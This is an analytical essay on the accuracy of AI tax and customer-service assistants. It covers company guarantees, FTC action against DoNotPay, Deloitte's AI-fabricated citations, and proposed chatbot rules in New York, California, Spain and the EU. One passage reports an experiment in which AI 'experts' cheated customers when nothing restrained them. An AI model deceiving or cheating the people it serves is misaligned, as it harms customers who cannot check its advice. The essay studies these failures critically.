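For the 2024 filing season, two large American tax companies, Intuit and H&R Block, offered customers generative AI assistants, with Intuit's built into its TurboTax software. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tested both with help from tax professionals. According to The Washington Post's *TurboTax and H&R Blocks AI chatbots are giving bad tax advice*, TurboTax's assistant gave wrong or unhelpful answers to more than half of 16 questions, and still failed a quarter of the time after Intuit changed it. H&R Block's assistant failed on more than 30%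 of the questions.

Fowler called his results anecdotal, and 16 questions are too few to rank the two products. An assistant that fails on nine of 16 could have a true failure rate between about one-third and three-quarters. The count also combines wrong answers with useless ones, which do less harm.

One question, which Steinhardt (2024) also reports in *Tech Columnist*, was about a student at college in another state. The right answer depends on facts like where the student earned money, so a good adviser would ask about them before answering. An assistant that guesses may give an answer that is right for most families but wrong for this one.

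Both companies declined to tell Fowler how accurate their assistants were, but they did warn customers. H&R Block described its assistant as "still learning" and asked people to review all its responses, according to WNYC Studios.

Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, cited the tests when she told people not to rely solely on AI for tax advice. Thomson Reuters' *Do Not Solely Rely on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate* reports that she said the IRS's own bots gave only predetermined responses. This limits what the bots can answer but lets the agency check every answer in advance.

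### Tax assistants in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the two companies' assistants during the 2025 or 2026 filing season. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to today's products because the models behind such assistants have improved a great deal.

The companies have meanwhile expanded their assistants. TurboTax's *What is Intuit Assist?* (2026) describes software that checks a return for mistakes as the customer fills it in and searches the customer's data for deductions. For the 2026 season, H&R Block added AI Tax Assist to its desktop software as well as its online product, and advertised instant answers at any hour.

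Intuit does not use generative AI for the calculations themselves, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Keela Robison, an Intuit executive, told Money (2026) in February that the company had tested leading AI models and found that they were not yet reliable enough to prepare taxes. Intuit might reach a different conclusion with today's models.

Using ordinary software instead of generative AI for the arithmetic is sensible, but it doesn't protect customers from bad advice. If the assistant tells the designer not to enter her equipment, the software will calculate her tax accurately, but from incomplete information.

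Three people asked the general chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven questions for NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*. The chatbots did well on questions with one clear answer. But they gave inconsistent answers when asked again and made assumptions about the person asking.

### What the accuracy guarantees cover

Both companies advertise guarantees of accuracy and of the largest possible refund. A guarantee is promising for a credence good because it commits the seller to paying for mistakes the buyer could not have spotted, but how much it achieves depends on its terms.

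Intuit (2026) sets out its guarantees for 2025 returns in TurboTax's terms of service. Customers who prepare their own return get these two:

- **Accurate calculations.** Intuit reimburses a penalty or interest if the cause is solely a calculation error on a form. It excludes cases where the customer entered something inaccurately or put it in the wrong category, which is just what someone following bad advice is likely to do. The customer still has to pay the missing tax.
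- **Maximum refund.** If the customer later files an amended return by another method, using identical information, and gets a larger refund, Intuit returns the price of the software. Users of the free version get $30.

A customer can therefore be paid for a missed deduction, but only if they gave TurboTax the relevant information and the software failed to use it. The designer who left out her equipment on her assistant's advice would have to add it to her amended return. That return would no longer contain the same information as the original, so Intuit could refuse to pay.

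The maximum-refund guarantee lasts for seven years, but taxpayers generally have only three years to claim a refund from the IRS. Someone who discovers a missed deduction in the fifth year would usually get no larger refund and so could not meet Intuit's condition.

Customers who pay for help from one of Intuit's human experts get more protection. Intuit reimburses penalties and interest caused by the expert's mistakes, including mistakes in advice on a particular topic. It doesn't mention the assistant's advice in any of its guarantees. Elsewhere in the terms, Intuit warns that assistants may be inaccurate and makes customers "solely responsible" for the results of using them. It also limits its total liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

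H&R Block's *Online Services Agreement* (2025), which covers 2024 returns, makes much the same distinction. The company reimburses penalties and interest caused by an arithmetic error in its software, a tax professional's error on the return, or incorrect advice in a chat with one of its human advisers. The agreement does not list AI Tax Assist's answers among these causes. The company pays a software user at most $10,000, and it will not reimburse a penalty that results from claiming a deduction the software suggested.

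If a customer finds a software error that entitles them to a larger refund, H&R Block returns its fee and lets them amend the return for free. But the customer must make the claim in the same calendar year, and the guarantee doesn't apply if their refund was smaller because they chose not to claim a deduction. Someone who left out a deduction on the assistant's advice arguably made that choice. A newer public page, H&R Block's *We guarantee your maximum refund. And so much more*, has the same $10,000 limit and conditions.

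| What went wrong | TurboTax | H&R Block |
|---|---|---|
| The software miscalculated and the IRS charged a penalty | Penalty and interest | Penalty and interest, up to $10,000 |
| A human expert's advice led to a penalty | Penalty and interest, if the customer bought an expert service | Penalty and interest |
| The assistant's advice led to a penalty | Not listed | Not listed |
| The software missed a deduction despite having the information | Price of the software, or $30 | Price of the software and a free amendment |
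| The assistant talked the customer out of a deduction | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

The companies guarantee arithmetic, which software seldom gets wrong, but exclude the assistant's advice, which is much harder to get right. Lack of evidence cannot explain the exclusion, because H&R Block records what customers ask AI Tax Assist and what it answers, and already pays claims over human advice based on a chat transcript.

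Cost is not much of an obstacle to adding the assistant to the guarantee either. Suppose the assistant gave 20,000 customers the same wrong answer, and each underpaid by $440. If the IRS audited 1% of them and charged its usual 20% accuracy penalty, reimbursing those audited would cost the company $17,600 plus interest. But such a small bill would also give the company little incentive to make the assistant more accurate.

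Even read generously, the maximum-refund guarantee gives Intuit little reason to prevent overpayments. Suppose Intuit returned a $100 fee to customers like the designer who discovered the mistake, and one in 20 did. Each $440 overpayment would then cost Intuit $5 on average, so Intuit would bear about 1% of the loss. The few customers who found the mistake in time could get their $440 back from the IRS, but the others would lose it for good.

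### How often human tax preparers are wrong

The alternative to a tax assistant is often a human preparer, and investigators have repeatedly found that human preparers do the job badly. In most states, anyone may charge for preparing tax returns. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the IRS had no authority to require tests and training for all preparers, and GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) reports that Congress has still not granted that authority.

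*Paid Tax Return Preparers* (McTigue, 2014) describes 19 visits by GAO investigators to randomly chosen branches of commercial preparers in one metropolitan area. The investigators posed as either a waitress with cash tips or a mechanic with side income. Only two preparers calculated the correct refund. Another four came within $52 of it, and the remaining 13 claimed at least $100 too much. On average, the refunds were about $1,390 too high.

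Some of these errors were deliberate. Two preparers showed the mechanic what the refund would be with and without the side income, then left the income out. Three others omitted the waitress's tips and claimed a credit for a child who did not live with her. This made her refund $3,718 too large, which would have pleased her.

Price was no guide to quality. The waitress paid between $160 and $408, and the preparer who got her refund right charged $260.

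Brostek (2006), in GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, reported that preparers failed to claim all available deductions in seven of the nine cases where itemising would have saved the taxpayer money. Two of the 19 returns cost the taxpayer more than $1,500, while five claimed large refunds that were not due. In a 2008 test, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration paid for 28 returns from preparers without professional credentials, and 11 were correct.

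These tests were small, and the older ones are weak evidence about today's preparers, but the results of a more recent test were no better. In 2025 the Center for Taxpayer Rights, an advocacy group, sent testers to 53 preparers in six states. Every return for one simple household scenario contained errors, according to MYCPE ONE's *Mystery Shoppers Expose a Bigger Problem in Tax Preparation* (2026). The Tax Adviser's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* adds that preparers routinely failed to ask about income and who lived in the household.

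IRS staff are not a reliable alternative. *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that inspectors did not receive full assistance in 30 of 91 unannounced visits to the agency's help centres in 2025.

Assistants failed on a quarter or a half of the questions and preparers got 17 of 19 refunds wrong, but these rates don't show that assistants are better. The assistants answered single questions, while preparers had to make many decisions correctly to arrive at the right refund. Someone who gets each of ten independent decisions right 80% of the time will get all ten right only 11% of the time, which is about the success rate GAO found for preparers in 2014.

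A better argument for automation is that many of the preparers' mistakes came from not asking a question or from ignoring the answer. Ordinary tax software can ask every customer about tips and where each child lives, and it won't try to please them with a bigger refund unless its maker designs it to. McTigue also reported IRS data for 2006–2009 in which 60% of professionally prepared returns contained errors, compared with 50% of those that taxpayers prepared themselves. Preparers handle more complicated returns, so this does not prove that they made matters worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that replacing them with good software would harm customers.

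Standards for preparers may help too. GAO found that the odds of a return being accurate were 72% higher in Oregon, which required preparers to pass a test, than for comparable returns elsewhere in the country. If 45% of returns elsewhere were accurate, about 58% of Oregon's would be.

Federal penalties on tax preparers protect the government's revenue but do little for clients who overpay. A preparer who takes an unreasonable position that understates a client's tax can owe $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is greater. GAO lists no equivalent penalty for overstating the tax.

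### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, an American company that began by helping drivers contest parking tickets, sold subscriptions to software for legal problems. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that customers could sue for assault without a human lawyer. Legal documents are another credence good, because a customer whose claim fails cannot easily tell whether the document was poor or the case was weak.

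The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, brought a complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and that it had not hired or retained any lawyers. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations.

The FTC made the order final in early 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that it does.

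The complaint rested partly on the FTC's substantiation policy, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim about its product before the advertisement appears. How much evidence it needs depends partly on what experts in the field would expect, the cost of testing and the harm a false claim could do. A claim that software can replace a lawyer needs far more support than a claim that it is easy to use.

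The FTC only has to show that the claim would matter to buyers and that the company had no adequate basis for making it. It does not have to find a customer who lost a case because of a bad document, or prove that the software was worse than a lawyer. The burden of supporting the claim therefore falls on the seller, who can test the product.

DoNotPay's payment was modest, but it was about four times what a test might have cost. If a lawyer charged $100 to mark each answer, a company could check 500 answers for $50,000. A company that expected the FTC to act would do better to run the test before making the claim, or to drop the claim.

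The rule's main weakness is that a company can avoid it by dropping the claim. A bank that offers an assistant without advertising its accuracy has made no explicit claim to substantiate, however often the assistant is wrong. A company can also meet the requirement with an honest test and still give some customers bad advice. The FTC also has to choose its cases, and it acted against DoNotPay after people had been paying for the service for years.

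### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Individual taxpayers and DoNotPay's subscribers knew much less than the companies they paid. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was better able to judge the advice it bought when it hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms, to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department ran that system and had its own policy staff and lawyers. It paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it in July 2025.

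Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney who studies welfare law, noticed that the report cited a book by a colleague, a professor of constitutional law, on a subject outside her field. He had never heard of the book, and it did not exist. He found other invented sources, and the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte issued a corrected report in October, which disclosed that its team had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The corrected report listed 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

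The department had the expertise to find the problem, but nobody used it to check the references. If 14 of the 141 references were false, someone who looked up 20 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. At half an hour per reference, that would have taken ten hours.

False references are also unusually easy to detect, because anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a book exists. Judging whether a report's recommendations are right is much harder, and real references don't guarantee that they are. Deloitte would probably have received its full fee for a report with sound citations and bad advice.

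The refund did not help jobseekers, who bear the consequences if the government acts on a faulty review of the penalties. They were not party to the contract and had paid no fee.

The same kind of error appeared in Canada. In November 2025, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a provincial health-workforce plan contained at least four false citations. The province had paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations, and stood by its recommendations. Again, a reader outside the government found the errors, months after publication.

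### What triggers each penalty

| Penalty | What triggers it | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax guarantee | The IRS charges a penalty, or another method produces a larger refund | The assistant's advice, and deductions the customer never entered |
| Advertising law | A company makes a factual claim without adequate evidence | Wrong answers from a company that makes no such claim |
| Contractual refund | The buyer learns of a fault and the seller accepts that the work fell short | Bad recommendations without an obvious fault |

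Substantiation is the only one of the three that can work before anyone receives bad advice, because a company has to consider its evidence when it writes the advertisement. It is also the only one that gives the company a direct reason to measure accuracy. Intuit, for example, can use past claims to calculate what its guarantees will cost without knowing how many customers overpaid and never found out.

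A guarantee applies automatically, so a customer with a penalty notice does not have to prove that the company was careless or wait for a regulator to act. The companies could make their guarantees much more useful to people who rely on an assistant by treating its recorded answers like those of a human expert, and by counting a deduction it wrongly ruled out as a software error.

The customer would still have to discover the overpayment herself, unless the company reviewed a sample of returns and conversations after the filing season and told affected customers to amend their returns. Finding the designer's overpayment within three years would be worth $440 to her and would cost the company only the review and perhaps a refunded fee. But the company would also have to tell a satisfied customer that its advice had been wrong.

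## Rules for automated customer service

Guarantees, refunds and court awards usually cost a firm nothing until a customer has received bad advice, but a government can also tell firms in advance how to run their automated customer service. Most of these rules require firms to disclose that the customer is dealing with software and to offer a way to reach a person, but few require anyone to check whether the answers are right.

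### New York's proposal

On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against what Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, calls the "doom loop" of AI customer service. It would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever the company is based, if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. That description comes from Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. An old phone menu would count as well as a new assistant, according to Brinsa, whose article gives these details of the draft:

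- Firms would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine.
- A firm that promises customer service could not repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or erroneous answers.
- Customers should be able to join the queue for a person in a single step, such as pressing 0, and hear an estimated wait.
- At least once a year, firms would have to count the automated interactions that they resolved without a transfer to a person. They would also count those in which the customer had already used the system in the previous 72 hours.

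If a firm offered no way to reach a person, the department would presume that it was breaking the rule, though the firm could try to prove that it was treating customers properly. Customers would not have a right to speak to somebody immediately. When no human agent is free or the queue is unreasonably long, a firm could offer one of seven alternatives: the hours when staff are available, a phone number, live chat, a contact form, a text line, an email address, or a way to leave a message and be told when someone will call back.

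Firms would owe fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that, plus restitution to the people they harmed. Under a separate clause, relying on a technology would be no defence to a violation of any law the department enforces, including those unrelated to customer service. The tribunal in Moffatt's case reached much the same conclusion about Air Canada's chatbot, but with the clause the department would not have to argue the point each time.

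The department needs a rule partly because it can act against deceptive practices without one but not against unconscionable ones, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. A city bill introduced on 12 November would remove that limit. The bill defines unconscionable practices to include taking unfair advantage of a consumer's "lack of knowledge", which could cover much bad advice about credence goods.

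The department scheduled a hearing on the customer service rule for 19 November, and the rule was still a proposal on 17 November. The department proposed an earlier rule, on cancelling subscriptions, on 8 April 2026 and held a hearing on 8 May, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026). It announced the final version on 10 July, according to Orrick's *NYC moves to ban ‘junk fees,’ finalizes rule easing subscription cancellations* (2026). If the customer service rule took as long after its hearing, it would be final in late January 2027, and companies would then get a transition period.

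### The evidence and the objections

The city bases its case mainly on failures that customers notice, such as unfixed billing errors and refunds they cannot obtain. The department cited research by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy and Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group that published *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). It also cited the 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved a much smaller share of billing disputes than of returns.

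The Gartner figures are a good reason to worry about billing disputes, but they don't show that software is the cause. Billing disputes are harder than returns for human agents too, and the figures include no comparison with people handling the same disputes. The survey is also three years old, and many of the chatbots in it must have been far less capable than today's assistants.

Business groups have objected to similar measures. The US Chamber of Commerce criticised a set of AI bills before the City Council in October, in testimony by Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. It argued that broad definitions would cover routine customer service tools that pose little risk, and that the city should set clear standards before punishing anyone who fails to meet them.

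The second point also applies to the department's rule. A firm can easily tell whether it has a button for reaching a person, but it may not know how many wrong answers count as "repeatedly and unreasonably" giving erroneous information. The first point is weaker here, because an assistant that quotes cancellation fees is routine software but can still cost a customer hundreds of dollars.

### California, Spain and the European Union

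California's governor signed a customer service law three weeks before the city's administration called its own proposal the first of its kind in the country. The Right to Human Customer Service Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The law requires only a good-faith effort, however, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

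The time limit was the most disputed part of the bill. The March version gave companies five minutes, and the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called this too rigid. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned that artificial limits would rush staff and cause "unforced errors". The danger is real, since service centres that paid bonuses for short calls got hurried answers, and managers who must clear a queue within minutes might well put the same pressure on staff. Being able to book an appointment relieves much of this pressure.

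California's legislators disagreed about how useful customer service chatbots are. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says "everybody hates them". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says they answer routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, but cause harm in urgent or sensitive matters such as disputed debts. The Assembly committee's view fits the evidence better, since half of the customers in Gartner's 2026 survey thought generative AI made dealing with companies easier.

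The Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, unions supported it because chatbots without proper protections could displace workers. A right to speak to a person protects some service jobs whether or not it improves the advice, so the union's support is weak evidence of how well the law will work for customers.

Spain's parliament passed a broader customer service law in December 2025. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, and gives them about a year to adapt. These businesses may not rely on automated answers alone and must answer most calls within about three minutes. The law also provides for audits of service quality, but customers can already observe much of what it regulates, such as waiting times and deadlines for complaints.

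Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* explains that EU consumer law requires online sellers to give customers a way to contact them "quickly" and communicate "efficiently". Since June 2026, a newer EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has also entitled customers dealing with a chatbot or similar online tool to human help before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive also requires the firm to explain the product adequately, so at least one of its duties concerns the content of the answer.

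The European Commission has considered including a wider right to reach a person in its planned Digital Fairness Act. The Act would mainly cover manipulative design and other unfair practices online, and the Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Any duties in it would still need approval from the European Parliament and national governments, so they are probably years away.

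| Rule | Firms covered | Reaching a person | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Any firm doing business in the city | One-step transfer, or an alternative such as a callback | Proposed in October 2026 |
| California | Revenue of at least $500 million | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Spain | Large firms and basic services | On request | Passed in December 2025, with a year to adapt |
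| EU directive on distance financial services | Firms selling financial services at a distance | Before the contract, and sometimes afterwards | Applies since June 2026 |

### The abandoned federal plan

The US government once came close to proposing a similar rule for banks. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, published a report estimating that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The bureau described customers trapped in loops and warned that a wrong answer could lead someone to choose the wrong product or pay a fee. It added that a bank might be breaking the law by giving such an answer.

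In August 2024 the bureau announced plans to require financial companies to let callers reach a person by pressing a single button. It also planned to identify when a chatbot's failures were illegal. The plans went no further after the change of administration in January 2025.

New York's rule revives part of that programme. Samuel Levine, the city's commissioner, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He told reporters that companies had "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and block refunds, and that he wanted other cities and states to copy the rule.

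US senators from both parties introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would make companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI and transfer them to a human agent in the United States if they ask. The bill's main purpose is to keep jobs in the country, and an agent's location has no obvious bearing on whether the answer is right.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with software

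New York City's proposed rules would make it a deceptive practice not to tell customers clearly at the start that no human is answering (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). The notice is the same whether the assistant gives wrong answers 2% of the time or 20%, so it can improve a customer's decision only if the use of software is a reliable sign of bad advice.

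In a 2019 study by Luo, Tong and colleagues, competent chatbots called about 6,200 customers of a financial company to offer them loans. Telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. These customers found the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it followed the same script. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came late in the call, and among people who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI since then, so the 80% figure is probably out of date.

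In Erlei's newer market experiment, customers were often wise to avoid the AI experts, which cheated when nothing restrained them. Customers were warier of AI experts than of human experts, but this extra caution disappeared when the AI experts posted prices like those of honest human experts.

The same notice put people off competent software in one experiment and protected some people from dishonest software in the other. In the worked example about cost per contact, each customer whom the notice sends to a human agent saves the firm and its customers a total of $4.50 if the assistant is wrong 15% of the time, but costs them $2.50 if it is wrong 8% of the time.

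A notice with the error rate for each type of question would be much more useful. A customer who read that the assistant gets opening hours wrong 1% of the time and repayment charges wrong 15% of the time would know when to ask for a person. The firm would have to measure both rates first.

Firms might also avoid the disclosure rule by keeping a person nominally involved. A human agent who sends all of the software's suggested replies without reading them gives customers the software's advice under a human name. It is debatable whether technology then makes "substantially all" of the communication.

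### Who benefits from a route to a human agent

Customers have to suspect a problem before they press 0 for a transfer. In the earlier comparison, 15 of every 100 conversations with Assistant B ended with the customer giving up, and another 15 ended with the customer accepting a wrong answer. A one-step transfer could help everyone who gave up, but it wouldn't help those who accepted a wrong answer, because they think they already have what they came for.

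Helping the first group is still worth a lot. People with billing disputes know the money has left their account and the assistant has not returned it. Brinsa quotes a public comment from a New Yorker who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. The customer asked only for voicemail, which is one of the alternatives in the draft.

The transfer also has to lead to somebody who can fix the problem. Brinsa imagines a representative who takes the complaint but cannot reverse the charge. Brinsa notes that the records New York wants firms to keep would show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person corrected the charge. Human agents may also be wrong, as those at the Canadian tax office often were.

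A right to a human agent could even make wrong answers more common, because it makes it more expensive for a firm when its assistant is honest about its limits. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. As in the earlier example, a wrong answer does $100 of harm, the firm bears 10% of it, and a human agent costs $6 and is wrong 5% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Expected cost to the firm | Expected harm to the customer |
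|---|---|---|
| Says it cannot help, and offers no one else | $0 | The question goes unanswered |
| Guesses | $4.00 | $40 |
| Passes the question to a human agent | $6.50 | $5 |

With no rule, the firm's cheapest option is to leave the customer stuck, the doom loop the city wants to end. If a rule removes that option, the cheapest is to let the assistant guess, and the customer does far worse than with a human agent. Few managers would choose this deliberately, but a manager who tunes the assistant to meet a target for fewer transfers could end up with the same result.

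The right to a person must therefore be paired with the ban on erroneous answers. If the firm bore more than about 17% of the harm in this example, it would save money by passing the question on.

### Would the fines make firms more accurate?

The ban's strength depends on what "repeatedly" means. A customer who believes a wrong answer about a fee does not ask again, so the assistant has misled that customer only once, though it may have told 2,000 other people the same thing. If the department counts repetition across customers, the ban applies directly to errors that customers never notice. Otherwise, it mostly applies when a customer is stuck in a loop with the assistant.

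The size of the penalty also depends on how the department counts violations. The assistant in the worked example saves $5.50 a contact, so it would recover a $3,500 fine in about 640 contacts. A single fine for an entire faulty system would be trivial for a large bank. But if each wrong answer were a separate violation, the fines would cancel the saving once the city fined about one in 95 of the assistant's errors.

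The fine would be a powerful incentive, but it would apply only to wrong answers from software, not to the same answers from a human agent. A firm might then keep human agents who were wrong more often than an assistant, or have human agents read out the assistant's answers.

Restitution may matter more than the fines. Suppose an assistant gave 2,000 customers the same wrong answer and each lost $100. The firm would pay $20,000 if one in ten noticed and claimed, but $200,000 if the department found the error in the firm's records and made it repay everyone, including customers who did not know they had lost money.

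The department could do this, since it can subpoena records, and WilmerHale reports that the city has given it more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. But somebody first has to suspect an error, and customers will mostly complain about failures they can see. California's law similarly depends on public prosecutors, since it bars customers from suing. Its penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones.

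### Counting repeat contacts

New York's 72-hour figure would be a better measure than the containment rate, because a firm could no longer present every conversation without a transfer as a success if its customers kept coming back.

The city's count of people who come back would still be hard to interpret, partly because it would include people who came back about something new. At Taobao, where human agents handled the chats, customers came back with the same issue within three days after 38% of chats. An assistant with the same rate might be no worse than the staff it replaced. A useful report would give the rate for both the assistant and the staff, on the same kinds of question.

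Seventy-two hours is far too short to catch wrong answers that customers believe. Mrs H discovered her bank's mistake more than six months after asking about her mortgage, and a customer whom an assistant wrongly talks out of a refund may never find out. A firm would probably record both cases as resolved without a transfer.

A rule can require firms to compile the figures without requiring them to publish the results. The department can use unpublished figures to choose which firms to investigate, but customers would need published figures to choose a bank.

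### Rules that test the answer itself

Financial regulators already have a way to check advice that customers cannot judge. In many countries, someone who recommends an investment has a duty of suitability: they must find out about the customer's finances and aims and recommend only what fits them. The adviser must also keep records, so a regulator can later compare the recommendation with the customer's circumstances, even if the customer never complained. The EU's securities regulator said in 2024 that these duties apply in full when a firm uses AI.

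Most questions to an assistant, such as how a repayment charge works, fall outside these duties because answering them does not count as recommending an investment. Firms also have a reason to keep their assistants from giving regulated advice. Commonwealth Bank, for example, says its Companion does not provide financial advice, although customers may ask it how to save for a house.

Since July 2023, Britain's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get. A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must take appropriate action, which may include compensation, even if no one has complained. For credence goods, the firm is the right party to bear this responsibility, because it has the records and customers do not know that they need them. However, the duty does not specify how many of its automated assistant's answers a bank must check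 or how to grade them.

A more specific rule could require firms to grade a random sample of conversations every year and report the error rate. Whether it worked would depend largely on three details.

First, someone other than the firm should draw the sample or at least check the grading. New York's technology office graded its own MyCity chatbot, and auditors found that the office had overstated the chatbot's accuracy.

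Second, firms should report error rates for simple and difficult subjects separately. A bank that answers 90,000 balance enquiries with 1% errors and 10,000 mortgage questions with 30% errors has an overall error rate of 3.9%. That average looks reassuring, but customers with mortgage questions could not use it to judge how reliable their answers are.

Third, a firm that finds a wrong answer should search its records for other customers who received the same answer and tell them it was wrong. This would help those customers more than any published rate. Firms would resist this rule the most, because each discovery would lead to claims that customers would not otherwise have made.

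None of the measures in New York, California or Spain clearly requires this kind of test. New York's city comptroller recommended structured testing of the MyCity chatbot in 2025, but the city's proposal for companies relies on counting transfers and repeat contacts.

### What the rules would cost

A right to reach a human agent is fairly cheap to provide where most customers are content with the assistant. For every 100 conversations, Assistant B costs $50, at 50 cents each, plus $120 for the 20 customers who reach a human agent. If the 15 who would otherwise give up also reached one, the total would rise from $170 to $260. Human agents would cost $600 for all 100 conversations, so the firm would keep about four-fifths of its saving from automation.

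The cost would be higher if many customers skipped the assistant, or if a strict time limit forced the firm to pay staff to wait for busy periods. New York's alternatives and California's appointments reduce the need for idle staff, and the queue discourages customers from skipping the assistant. If the assistant is wrong three percentage points more often than a human agent and $100 is at stake, a customer gains $3 on average by choosing the person. Someone who values their time at $15 an hour would wait up to 12 minutes for that gain.

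Firms would pay these costs first, but where all competitors face the same rule, they can pass much of the cost on in prices. Customers who never need help would then pay a little for those who do. An extra 90 cents per contact is $1.80 a year for somebody who gets in touch twice. In return, customers with a problem would spend less of their own time on it, time that firms don't record in their accounts.

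Checking the answers costs a small firm more per customer than it costs a large one, because the sample size depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the number of customers. The table uses the earlier estimate that grading 1,000 conversations costs $20,000.

| Contacts a year | Cost of the check per contact | Share of the $5.50 saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $4.00 | 73% |
| 100,000 | $0.20 | 4% |
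| 1,000,000 | $0.02 | 0.4% |

A rule could exempt small firms, as California's does, or let them grade only 100 conversations, for $2,000. If an assistant's true error rate were 15%, a sample of that size would usually give an estimate within about seven percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank two similar shops, but precise enough to identify an assistant that is wrong a third of the time. Small firms often buy the same assistant, so its vendor could also test it once for all of them, and each firm would then check only the answers that depend on its own prices and policies.
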